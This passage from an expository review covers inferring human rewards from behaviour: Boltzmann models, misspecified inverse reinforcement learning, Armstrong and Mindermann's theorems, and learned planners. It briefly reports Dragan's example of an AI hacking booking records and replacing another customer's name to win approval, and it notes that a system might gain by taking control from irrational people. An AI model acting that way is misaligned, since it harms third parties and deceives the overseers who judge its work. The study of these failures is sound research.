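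The other two log losses are about what we would expect if this difference in behaviour only split the four rewards into two groups. Two groups of two would give a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693, and groups of three and one would give 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.824.

The last two columns are weaker evidence. Chan and colleagues produced them by searching for the best-fitting weights, and they started the search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck. They also tested only one reward function. The test compares degrees of short-sightedness, because the simulation advanced in steps of a tenth of a second and even the most far-sighted driver planned less than a second ahead.

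A system that imitated the short-sighted drivers would sometimes leave the road, so behaviour that helps an observer infer rewards is not always worth copying. In the gridworld, a person who plans five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. A rational person goes to the larger reward in both cases, so an observer cannot tell whether the smaller one has any value.

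Chan and colleagues also prove that an observer can identify a reward from Boltzmann-rational behaviour even when optimal behaviour would reveal nothing about it. An observer who knows β can infer how strong a preference is from how often the person makes mistakes.

All these results depend on what the observer already knows about the person's bias. Each simulated person had a single bias that followed a known formula exactly, and even the approximate observers knew roughly what kind of error to expect. The simulations don't test whether anyone can learn how people are irrational, though Chan and colleagues argue that this is probably easier than making people act rationally.

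Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that one kind of bias cannot be identified from actions alone. Suppose a person keeps returning to a café that serves a good meal 80% of the time, but notices only three quarters of the good meals. This person learns and chooses exactly like an unbiased person whose café serves a good meal 60% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices, and not the meals, cannot tell the two people apart.

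Dragan's later view is less hopeful than the 2021 paper. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, given while she worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) described several ways human feedback goes systematically wrong. In one example, a person asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking records and replaces another customer's name. The person approves because they see only a successful reservation.

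Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on one estimate. This helps when the feedback has not covered some feature of the world, but she warns that it does not help when the feedback is systematically biased.

### People who teach and people who merely act

People who know that a machine is learning from them may choose their actions to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer to assume that a person is teaching or merely acting when it is unclear which.

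Suppose an observer wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and thinks both answers equally likely. If it is allowed, a person who is just crossing the park takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a person who is teaching the observer always takes the grass to show that it is fine. When someone takes the pavement, the observer's probability that the grass is forbidden rises to two thirds if the observer assumes the person is just crossing the park, and to 100% if the observer assumes the person is teaching. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just crossing the park.

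Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let U(person, observer) be how well the pair does, for example how accurate the observer's inference is. Then

U(teacher, expects teaching) ≥ U(teacher, expects acting) ≥ U(actor, expects acting) ≥ U(actor, expects teaching)

The first and last inequalities hold because each observer responds optimally to the kind of person they expect. The middle one holds because teaching is, by definition, at least as helpful as acting to an observer who expects acting. An observer who mistakes an actor for a teacher therefore never does better than one who mistakes a teacher for an actor.

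To test this, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and others, in which 60 people recruited online moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point, so the scoring rule could serve as the true reward. One group earned points only for their own moves. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would watch their demonstration and that they would also earn the learner's points. This group tended to visit several safe colours and to circle over safe tiles.

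As the theory predicts, inference was significantly less accurate when the observer assumed people were teaching but they were merely acting than when it assumed they were merely acting but they were teaching. Even for people who were teaching, assuming that they were merely acting gave slightly more accurate inference, although that difference was not significant. In simulations where teachers followed the assumed model exactly, assuming teaching worked better, so the real teachers must have departed from the model enough to remove that advantage.

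One reason was that some people in the teaching group seem not to have taught. The model of acting was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who merely acted, but the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught, the accuracy of the observer who expected teaching fell to 90%. That observer was still more accurate than the one who expected acting, so this mixture cannot fully explain the result with real people. The rest must come from differences the researchers had not identified.

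### Better prediction with worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the observer by using a model that mixed teaching and acting. The mixed model predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either model alone, but the inferred rewards were no more accurate.

One paper proves that a decision model can predict behaviour better than another and still lead to worse inference. In a version of its example with diners, three people like hot food, and two of them order curry and one orders soup. Six people like mild food, and four of them order rice and two order soup. An accurate model gives exactly these frequencies, while an inaccurate one assumes that people who like mild food order soup two times in three.

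An observer who starts out thinking that the two tastes are equally common learns nothing from a soup order under the accurate model. Under the inaccurate model, the observer gives a probability of two thirds to mild food, which happens to be the true share among those who ordered soup. Multiplied over all nine diners, the probabilities of their true tastes come to 0.148 with the inaccurate model and 0.125 with the accurate one. (Milli and Dragan print a lower figure for the inaccurate model, which would contradict their claim, but the claim is correct.)

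The inaccurate model does better here only because its error compensates for a wrong prior. If the observer knew that twice as many people like mild food, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. When the prior is right, no model can beat the true one on average. Real observers have neither the true model nor the right prior, so they cannot count on a model that predicts choices better to give better inferences.

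Steinhardt and Evans had raised a similar concern in a 2017 post about misspecified models in IRL. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, may do worse. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the first model wrongly predicts that the person will keep doing the boring work.

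They also calculated what an observer would infer about an invented procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work has a utility of -1 for her, and finishing brings a later reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. An optimal person would write the paper on day one or not at all, but Alice writes it on the last day. After six days of waiting, an observer who allows for random noise but not for hyperbolic discounting is very confident that the reward isn't worth the work to her. When she finishes the paper, this observer's estimate returns almost to where it began, because the observer now attributes all her behavior to noise. An observer who also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the reward.

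Other examples in the post are about what people know. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may appear to want a walk, and someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. These are thought experiments, so they show how an inference can fail but not how often it does.

### Real people with assigned rewards

Since 2022, several experiments have tested decision models on real people who were taught a scoring rule. In one game, a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, and participants say which of two short paths they prefer. The usual decision model adds up the rewards along each path and applies the Boltzmann formula to the totals. An alternative, the regret model, applies the formula to how much each path loses compared with optimal play.

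Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for picking up a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which is ten moves away. One path goes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. Another goes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. The usual model predicts that people prefer the first path 73% of the time. But the first path leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the goal instead of 7, so it loses 5 points compared with optimal play, while the second loses none. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the second path 99% of the time.

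*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared the two models on real people's choices in this game. With small samples of choices, the regret model more often led to a reward function that produced near-optimal play. With large samples, both models always led to near-optimal play, although the regret model usually scored a little higher. The main drawback of the less suitable model in this task was therefore that it needed more choices to learn a good reward function.

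In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to train people to choose as a model assumes, instead of changing the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) They taught ten people to compare paths by total reward and another ten to compare them by regret, with ten more as a control group. Both kinds of training made choices fit the intended model significantly better.

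Rewards inferred from the choices of people trained in regret led to near-optimal play more often than rewards inferred from untrained people's choices. Training in total reward had the opposite effect, even though people's choices fitted the assumed model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the total-reward model, under which the reward is hard to determine even from choices that follow the model. When people trained in regret moved to a different game, their choices fitted the regret model no better than the control group's, yet the inferred rewards improved. In these experiments, then, a better fit was neither necessary nor sufficient for better inferred rewards, which is consistent with Milli and Dragan's argument. However, the groups were small, and the researchers judged the inferred rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test.

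Asking nine people which path "has better immediate outcomes", instead of which path they preferred, moved their choices slightly but significantly towards the total-reward model.

Simulated judgements can miss much of this variation. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores, but simulated raters did not. The paper warns against testing methods on simulated feedback alone. But the participants' true rewards were unknown, so nobody can tell which differences were mistakes and which reflected something the score left out.

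Researchers still often simulate judgements when they need a known bias. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for biased judgements. They used questions with known answers and, by default, marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four pairs. This let them check results against the correct answers, but the judgements were simulated rather than made by real raters.

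When experimenters pay people to follow a scoring rule, the participants make real errors, but only in pursuing a goal they have been given. Such an experiment cannot reproduce the case of Bob, a smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's post who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, though perhaps only because he is addicted. The dispute is about whether smoking belongs in Bob's reward function, so an experimenter could not settle it by assigning him one.

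## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

More data would not settle what Bob the smoker wants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an extreme case that he calls the easy goal inference problem. An observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

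A table of Bob's behaviour would list whether he smokes after a bad day, whether he would pay for a treatment, and what he would say if asked whether he wanted to quit. The table would not mark any of these entries as mistakes, so a system that followed it would buy cigarettes whenever Bob would. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", and doubts that it would be easier to write down than a complete account of human behaviour.

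Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. Rawat and Rust describe a large example, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision spread far beyond one task.

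### Three explanations of one order

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into theorems. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, their word for the decision model. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer would add nothing.

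A diner who always orders dish A and never dish B faces a task with one state and two actions. At least three pairs of a reward function (what the diner wants) and a planner (how the diner chooses) are compatible with this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | What a system should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | B |
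| Indifferent: orders A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

The indifferent planner also fits every other reward function, including one that gives 1 to B and 0 to A. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows more generally that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

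Suppose the diner may like A better, like B better or like them equally. A planner assigns one of the two dishes to each of these three cases, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 pairs of preference and planner. The diner orders A in 12 of these pairs, four for each case. An observer who starts with all 24 pairs equally likely therefore still gives each case a probability of one third after seeing the diner order A.

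The same three explanations exist for any policy. The greedy one gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. A system using this explanation would treat the person's choices as faultless and copy them. If it used the anti-greedy explanation, it would avoid everything the person does, and if it used the indifferent one, it would have no basis for choosing one action over another.

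### Why more situations do not help

If people always chose optimally, observing them in enough different environments would resolve every ambiguity that matters about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when people can err, the ambiguity between wants and errors can remain no matter how many environments we observe them in.

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p does with its negative. Then

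(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

In the lunch example, p might be a sensible planner and R a taste for good lunches. The reversed pair describes an office worker who hates good lunches but plans so badly that they always get them. If the café becomes busier, both workers stay in the canteen. The first stays because the canteen is now the better choice, and the second because it is now the worse choice by their own standard and they reliably choose what is worse. They would make the same choices however the café, the park or the canteen changed, so we cannot tell them apart by their behaviour.

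An observer can sometimes learn more by intervening than by only watching. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias, a tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. A user without the bias gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two kinds of user became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds of forced failures, or after 27 rounds if users could choose freely. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use.

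Their test works because the observer has already narrowed the possibilities to two kinds of user. Someone who likes the option for its own sake would also keep choosing it. The observer also learns nothing from forced failures about the café customer who notices only three quarters of the good meals, because that customer perceives bad meals correctly. An intervention can fill in more of Christiano's table, but its result would already be in a complete table.

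### How much a wrong guess can cost

The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result about corrupted reward signals and point out that any policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

The reversed reward function shows why. Suppose the system's policy gets a reward of v under R, where the best policy would get b and the worst w. Its regret is b − v. Under −R, the system gets −v and the best policy gets −w, so its regret is v − w. The two regrets add up to b − w, the largest regret any policy could have under R, so at least one of them is at least half of that. With two dishes and rewards between −1 and 1, always serving A could lead to a regret of 2. Tossing a coin for each meal lowers the largest possible expected regret to 1, and no policy can do better.

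The bound describes the worst case and assumes that every reward function remains possible. A system with good reason to think that R is much more likely than −R can expect far less regret.

### Preferring the shortest explanation

Scientists often find that many explanations fit the same data equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists usually choose between them by preferring simpler curves. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, isn't enough to separate wants from errors.

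The complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, is measured here by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns the pair into the policy. The three degenerate pairs are always close to this minimum, because they are hardly longer than the policy itself. For example, a program for the greedy pair needs only the policy, a line for the reward function that returns 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and a line for the planner that picks the action with the highest reward.

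It also takes only a few symbols to reverse a pair by searching for the lowest value instead of the highest and changing the sign of the rewards.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. A measure that counts running time still favours the indifferent planner, which doesn't use its reward function and so runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the length of the reward function doesn't exclude a reward of zero, and limiting only the length of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy planner. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a pair could meet this condition by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the others.

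These lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the pair that people would consider correct. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner or changing a sign are short. A language designed to describe human planning briefly would favour more sensible pairs, but only because its designer had built assumptions about people into it.

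### Whether the sensible explanation is longer

Occam's razor favours a degenerate pair only if the intended pair, the one people would consider reasonable, has a longer description. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it does and give three arguments.

First, human errors are detailed. In one experiment on anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner would have to specify the strength of this effect for each person and for each product, such as chocolate or wine. Second, what people count as an error depends on their culture, their history and even the order in which they are asked questions, so any particular division into wants and errors seems to contain information that the behaviour does not. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way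 to make the division without finding one.

These arguments show that the intended pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of length. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has N bits and a degenerate pair has N + 100. If the intended pair has N + 1,000 bits, the degenerate pair is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as likely. But if the intended pair is itself the shortest way to produce the behaviour, at about N bits, it is about 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the degenerate pair.

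The second possibility isn't absurd. If brains represent goals and plan towards them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might do the same, and a degenerate pair would have to contain that program. The history of the universe also has a degenerate description, an empty beginning followed by a law that lists every event, yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories. On the other hand, Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution. The shortest description of such a mess may not divide into a planner and a reward function, or may treat reproductive success as the goal.

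The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it seems the more serious one. If the changes of sign add three bits to the description, the intended pair starts out eight times as likely as its reverse. No observation can change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. In a language that described minimising more briefly than maximising, the reverse would start out more likely.

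So an observer needs some assumption about people beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, because it concerns what people ought to choose given their wants, and they compare the problem to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". Some of these assumptions are better than others. It is far safer to assume that diners don't try to make themselves miserable than that they discount the future by a factor of exactly 0.9 at each step.

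An observer can also learn a lot from a safe assumption. In the example with 24 pairs, suppose the observer assumes only that the diner orders the better dish when there is one. If the diner then orders A, the observer can rule out that B is better, and the probability that A is better rises from one third to two thirds. However, the same assumption would lead the observer to conclude that Bob the smoker wants to smoke.

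### Evidence about mistakes

The choice of assumption also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advert persuades a diner who used to order A to order B. The diner may be rational, with tastes that now depend on the advert, or may still want A and be making a mistake because of the advert. Both explanations fit the diner's behaviour before and after the advert. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even a system with the right reward function could gain by taking control away from an irrational person.

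A value learning system could adopt some of its assumptions from human judgement. People constantly attribute wants and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For example, almost everyone would say that a diner who misread the menu made a mistake, so a system could fairly safely correct the order.

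People agree less in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A system that relied on majority opinion would also reproduce any error that most people share.

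What people say about their wants is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already includes it. If the diner says "I keep ordering A, but I like B better", most listeners would believe it, but a reversed planner would make the diner misstate their preference as reliably as it makes them order the wrong dish. The observer therefore has to assume that people's statements about their wants are more often right than wrong. That modest assumption is enough to favour the intended pair over its reverse, but the observer still can't tell which statement to trust when Bob says in the morning that he wants to quit and denies it in the evening. Letting people reflect first may help, but the observer then has to decide which kinds of reflection count.

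An observer might also look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against an opponent who has been betting confidently. She has a very strong hand, and she calls, matching his bet. She may want his money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter him and think she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but the same call fits both.

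An observer could distinguish the two explanations of Alice's behaviour by examining her decision procedure. In one, she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. This evidence goes beyond behaviour, but to use it the observer must first establish that a quantity in Alice's head represents her chance of winning. Establishing this about a human brain is itself a hard problem.

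An observer can learn how a person errs from tasks with known rewards, but to apply what they learn to other tasks, they have to assume that the person makes the same kinds of mistake when the reward is unknown.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more general assumption, resource rationality. Under this assumption, apparent errors result from using limited time and computation sensibly. Habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. The anti-greedy planner becomes unlikely, because finding the worst option takes as much effort as finding the best, so a shortage of effort cannot explain it. Choices people make after longer thought also get more weight. If a diner who usually orders A switches to B whenever there is time to consider the menu, the observer should conclude that the diner probably prefers B.

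Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of this idea, in which behaviour that looks irrational now was a good use of limited computation in our ancestors' environments. They objected that it would be extremely difficult to carry out and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection does not apply to the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose if it assumes only that people pursue their own goals within their limits. That version still needs an independent account of those limits, because any choice could be explained by assuming strange enough limits on thinking.

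### How welfare economists identify mistakes

Economists need to separate wants from errors when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that starts from choices alone. Under this rule, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances, including those that should not affect the value of the options, such as their order on a menu.

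The rule cannot rank the dishes for the diner who chose A eight times and B twice, because the diner chose each dish at least once when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel let economists exclude choices that rest on a failure to process information correctly. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road. Stepping out this way is not evidence that the visitor wants to be hit by a car. If the diner misread the menu on the two days they ordered B, only the orders of A count, and the rule ranks A above B.

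This rule gives no ranking when a person's choices conflict, which makes it safer than a model that always returns an answer, but it is least useful where the conflict is deepest. Someone who plans to wait for a reward of 10 and then takes the 6 once it is within reach may understand both choices perfectly. The economist then has to leave the two rewards unranked or decide which choice to disregard, and the choices themselves don't show which one that should be.

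Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, writing at about the same time, argued that behaviour can reveal mistakes if we assume something about what people want. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times in a row, and someone prefers a bet that pays 10 on tails to a bet that pays 11 on heads. If this person cares only about money and wants more of it, they must believe that tails is more likely. Since the coin is fair, that belief is a mistake. The reasoning would fail for someone who enjoys betting on tails, but few people do. This approach helps less with Bob, because what he cares about is in dispute.

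### The objection to reward functions

Most of these proposals assume that a reward function, or at least a ranking, can represent what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and instead rely heavily on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a reward function may be the wrong description of what people value, even if an observer infers it accurately.

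A reward function scores each step by the present state and action, so it can't express the value of keeping a promise unless the state records that the promise was made. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting covers such cases because the state can include the whole history. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that utility functions over whole histories make inference harder. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a liking for apples explains the purchases, but so does a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other.

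Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to giving every option a single number, which implies that people can always rank two options or find them equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither and yet not consider them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in the second country would make it the better choice, but for many people it would not. The researchers cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. They suggest alternatives such as a separate number for each kind of value, or a range of numbers instead of one.

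A defender of reward functions can point out that a system has to act even when the person has no preference, and that acting consistently amounts to ranking the options. But that ranking would belong to the system rather than the person, so asking the person or leaving the decision to them may be better than maximising an invented number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions are compact and useful, that utility functions can describe preferences approximately, and that learning rewards is suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. The disagreement is largely about how far beyond such tasks the approximation holds.

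Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health or beauty. An observer who knows only which option someone prefers cannot tell what that person would prefer among new options. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where possible, and then decides.

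A richer description of values does not remove the ambiguity between wants and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem does not depend on rewards being numbers. A planner that ignores its input reproduces the behaviour equally well whether the input is one number per dish, several numbers or a list of reasons. The three-stage model also adds places where an error could occur. A diner who values both health and taste and orders A may care most about health, may wrongly believe that A is the healthier dish, or may have meant to order B.

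## Estimating the decision model from data

Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors, but an observer who adds a suitable assumption can learn much of the rest from data. Suppose a diner orders dish A eight times in ten. If habit alone would lead the diner to order A nine times in ten, the diner prefers B, but the orders do not show how strong the habit is. The observer could measure it with a game in which both dishes earn equal points. If the diner orders A nine times in ten in the game, the observer can attribute the imbalance to habit, since the points are equal, and allow for that habit when interpreting real meals. The observer must assume that the diner cares only about points in the game and has the same habit in real meals.

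### Learning a planner from behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a decision model can be estimated from data when the observer doesn't know what kind of error to expect. Their model is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated updates that solve the Bellman equation. It takes a task description and a reward function and returns a policy. Because its weights are adjustable, it can learn to plan with distorted transition probabilities or to depart from optimal planning in other ways.

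The network is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions. Gradient descent can then adjust either the weights or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.

Adjusting the planner and the reward together from a random start runs into the impossibility theorems, because many pairs fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. If a diner usually orders whatever is at the top of the menu, a single habit can explain the orders from a hundred different menus. Without that habit, the diner's favourite must have been at the top of nearly every menu. But a planner could also contain a separate rule for each menu, so the assumption helps only if the planner is simple. Shah told Filan in a podcast interview that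 the method relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

Even a simple planner could minimise a reversed reward, so the method needs one more assumption. Shah and colleagues tried two:

1. The observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks. Algorithm 1 trains the network on those tasks, freezes its weights, and then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks.
2. The person plans almost optimally. Algorithm 2 first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal planner and uses it to make a rough estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the weights and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

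They tested both algorithms on simulated people in 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. A move sometimes sent the person sideways. There were six types of simulated person: an optimal planner, a hyperbolic discounter who was naive about the discounting, another who was sophisticated about it, one who was overconfident that moves would succeed, one who was underconfident, and one who was short-sighted. Each type also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann formula, making twelve in all. Algorithm 1 learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. Algorithm 2 received 8,000 policies without rewards.

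The score was the true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table shows the average score across the simulated people.

| Planner used to infer the rewards | People without noise | People with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
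| Network trained by Algorithm 1 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network trained by Algorithm 2 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming either standard model. Knowing some of the rewards, as Algorithm 1 did, helped less than Shah and colleagues had expected. All of its advantage over Algorithm 2 came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom it scored about 99 and Algorithm 2 about 76. For the other ten simulated people, Algorithm 2 was slightly ahead (88.4 against 87.7). Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 2 benefited from starting with a near-optimal planner, because most of the simulated people were close to optimal.

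Shah and his coauthors conclude that the gain from learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from planning with a neural network. For an optimal person, inference with an exact planner scored 98.1, about ten points more than either of their algorithms. The network could perform only ten rounds of updates, and Shah told Filan that this was probably too few for it to represent optimal planning exactly. The network had learned poorly until Shah worked out by hand which weights it would need and found that it was missing a layer.

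That conclusion fits the results for people without noise. For those with noise, the exact planner scored only 48.1, because a model that assumes optimality cannot account for mistakes. A fairer test would have used an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise. Shah expected such a planner to do better than the network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour, but the paper gives no score for it. The experiment therefore shows that replacing an exact planner with a network hurts performance, but not that exact planning with a standard assumption would beat a learned bias when people are noisy.

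Learning the bias also had little room to improve the score, because the best policy in these grids depended mostly on which square had the highest reward. Someone with a systematic bias but no noise often reached that square eventually, so an observer who assumed optimality could identify it. Learning the bias might have helped more in a task that depended on trade-offs between many rewards.

Filan questioned the way Algorithm 2 encodes the belief that people are nearly optimal. The starting weights act like a prior, but their influence depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are. A penalty for moving away from the optimal weights would make the strength of the belief explicit, and Shah agreed that this seemed better.

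Filan also suggested paying real people in lottery tickets so that their rewards are known. If two tickets double the chance of winning, they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility, even if money is worth less to them the more they have. But people who overweight small probabilities would not value two tickets twice as much as one. The method therefore assumes that people lack one of the biases an observer might want to estimate.

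By the time of the interview, Shah mostly accepted that a Boltzmann model has the two most important properties, giving every action some probability and giving better actions higher probabilities. He still expected it to mistake systematic errors for preferences. He also doubted that the paper would matter for aligning advanced AI systems. For example, he thought a system asked to design a city would learn what people want mainly by reading, surveying residents and checking its plans with them, and would get much less than a fifth of its information from demonstrations.

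### Estimating how far people look ahead

A less flexible approach fixes the form of the decision model and estimates a few parameters. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that people run a known search procedure but stop early, and estimates when each person stops.

They don't use Boltzmann rationality because its probabilities depend on how good an action is, not on how hard it is to find that out. Suppose someone in a maze with an orange star and a blue star goes to the orange one when it is easy to find. In a second maze, the path to the orange star isn't any longer, but it takes more searching to find, and the person goes to the blue star. The values of the two goals are the same in both mazes, so the Boltzmann formula predicts the same choice. A limit on how much the person can search explains the different choice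 without assuming that what they want has changed.

If b is the budget, the number of steps for which the procedure runs, the probability that person i takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) = Σ pᵢ(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

where the sum runs over the possible budgets and pᵢ(b) says how often person i uses each one. The observer looks for the reward function and the budget probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely.

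Running the search separately for every possible budget would take too long. Jacob and colleagues therefore require an anytime algorithm, which can stop after any step and return its best answer so far. A single 20-step run then gives the answer for every budget up to 20 steps.

The first test used simulated people in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The simulated people looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and judged the positions they could reach by a rough estimate that ignored walls. The method recovered almost perfectly how many moves ahead they looked. When the Boltzmann model was fitted to the same people, β did not differ significantly between those who looked few moves ahead and those who looked many, so it did not measure how far they looked ahead.

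In new positions, the budget model correctly predicted the next move 44% of the time and the Boltzmann model 20%. Two models that assumed the same fixed search depth for everyone scored 5% and 16%. A random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time, so all three comparison models did worse than guessing, and beating them is weak evidence for the budget model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the budget model's remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, but some must come from randomness in the simulated people's choices, which no model could predict. The simulated people followed the budget model exactly, so this test shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

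They also applied the method to two datasets of human behaviour. One has 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. Here the budget is the number of times the players reason about each other. Suppose a listener who takes words literally would pick the right colour 50% of the time on hearing "purple" and 80% of the time on hearing "blue". A speaker who reasons once about this listener, and chooses between the two words in proportion to their chance of success, says "blue" 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62% of the time. The other dataset contains chess games between people.

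Across the three tasks, the budget models did as well as Boltzmann models or better, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill, their partners' skill and the difficulty of the task. But the players' goals in colour naming and chess were obvious. These data can show that a budget describes how people fall short of a goal, but they don't test whether the method can discover an unknown goal. The estimate also depends on having chosen the right search procedure. If people search in some other way, the model can only account for the difference by changing its estimates of the budget and the rewards.

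### Estimating what people notice

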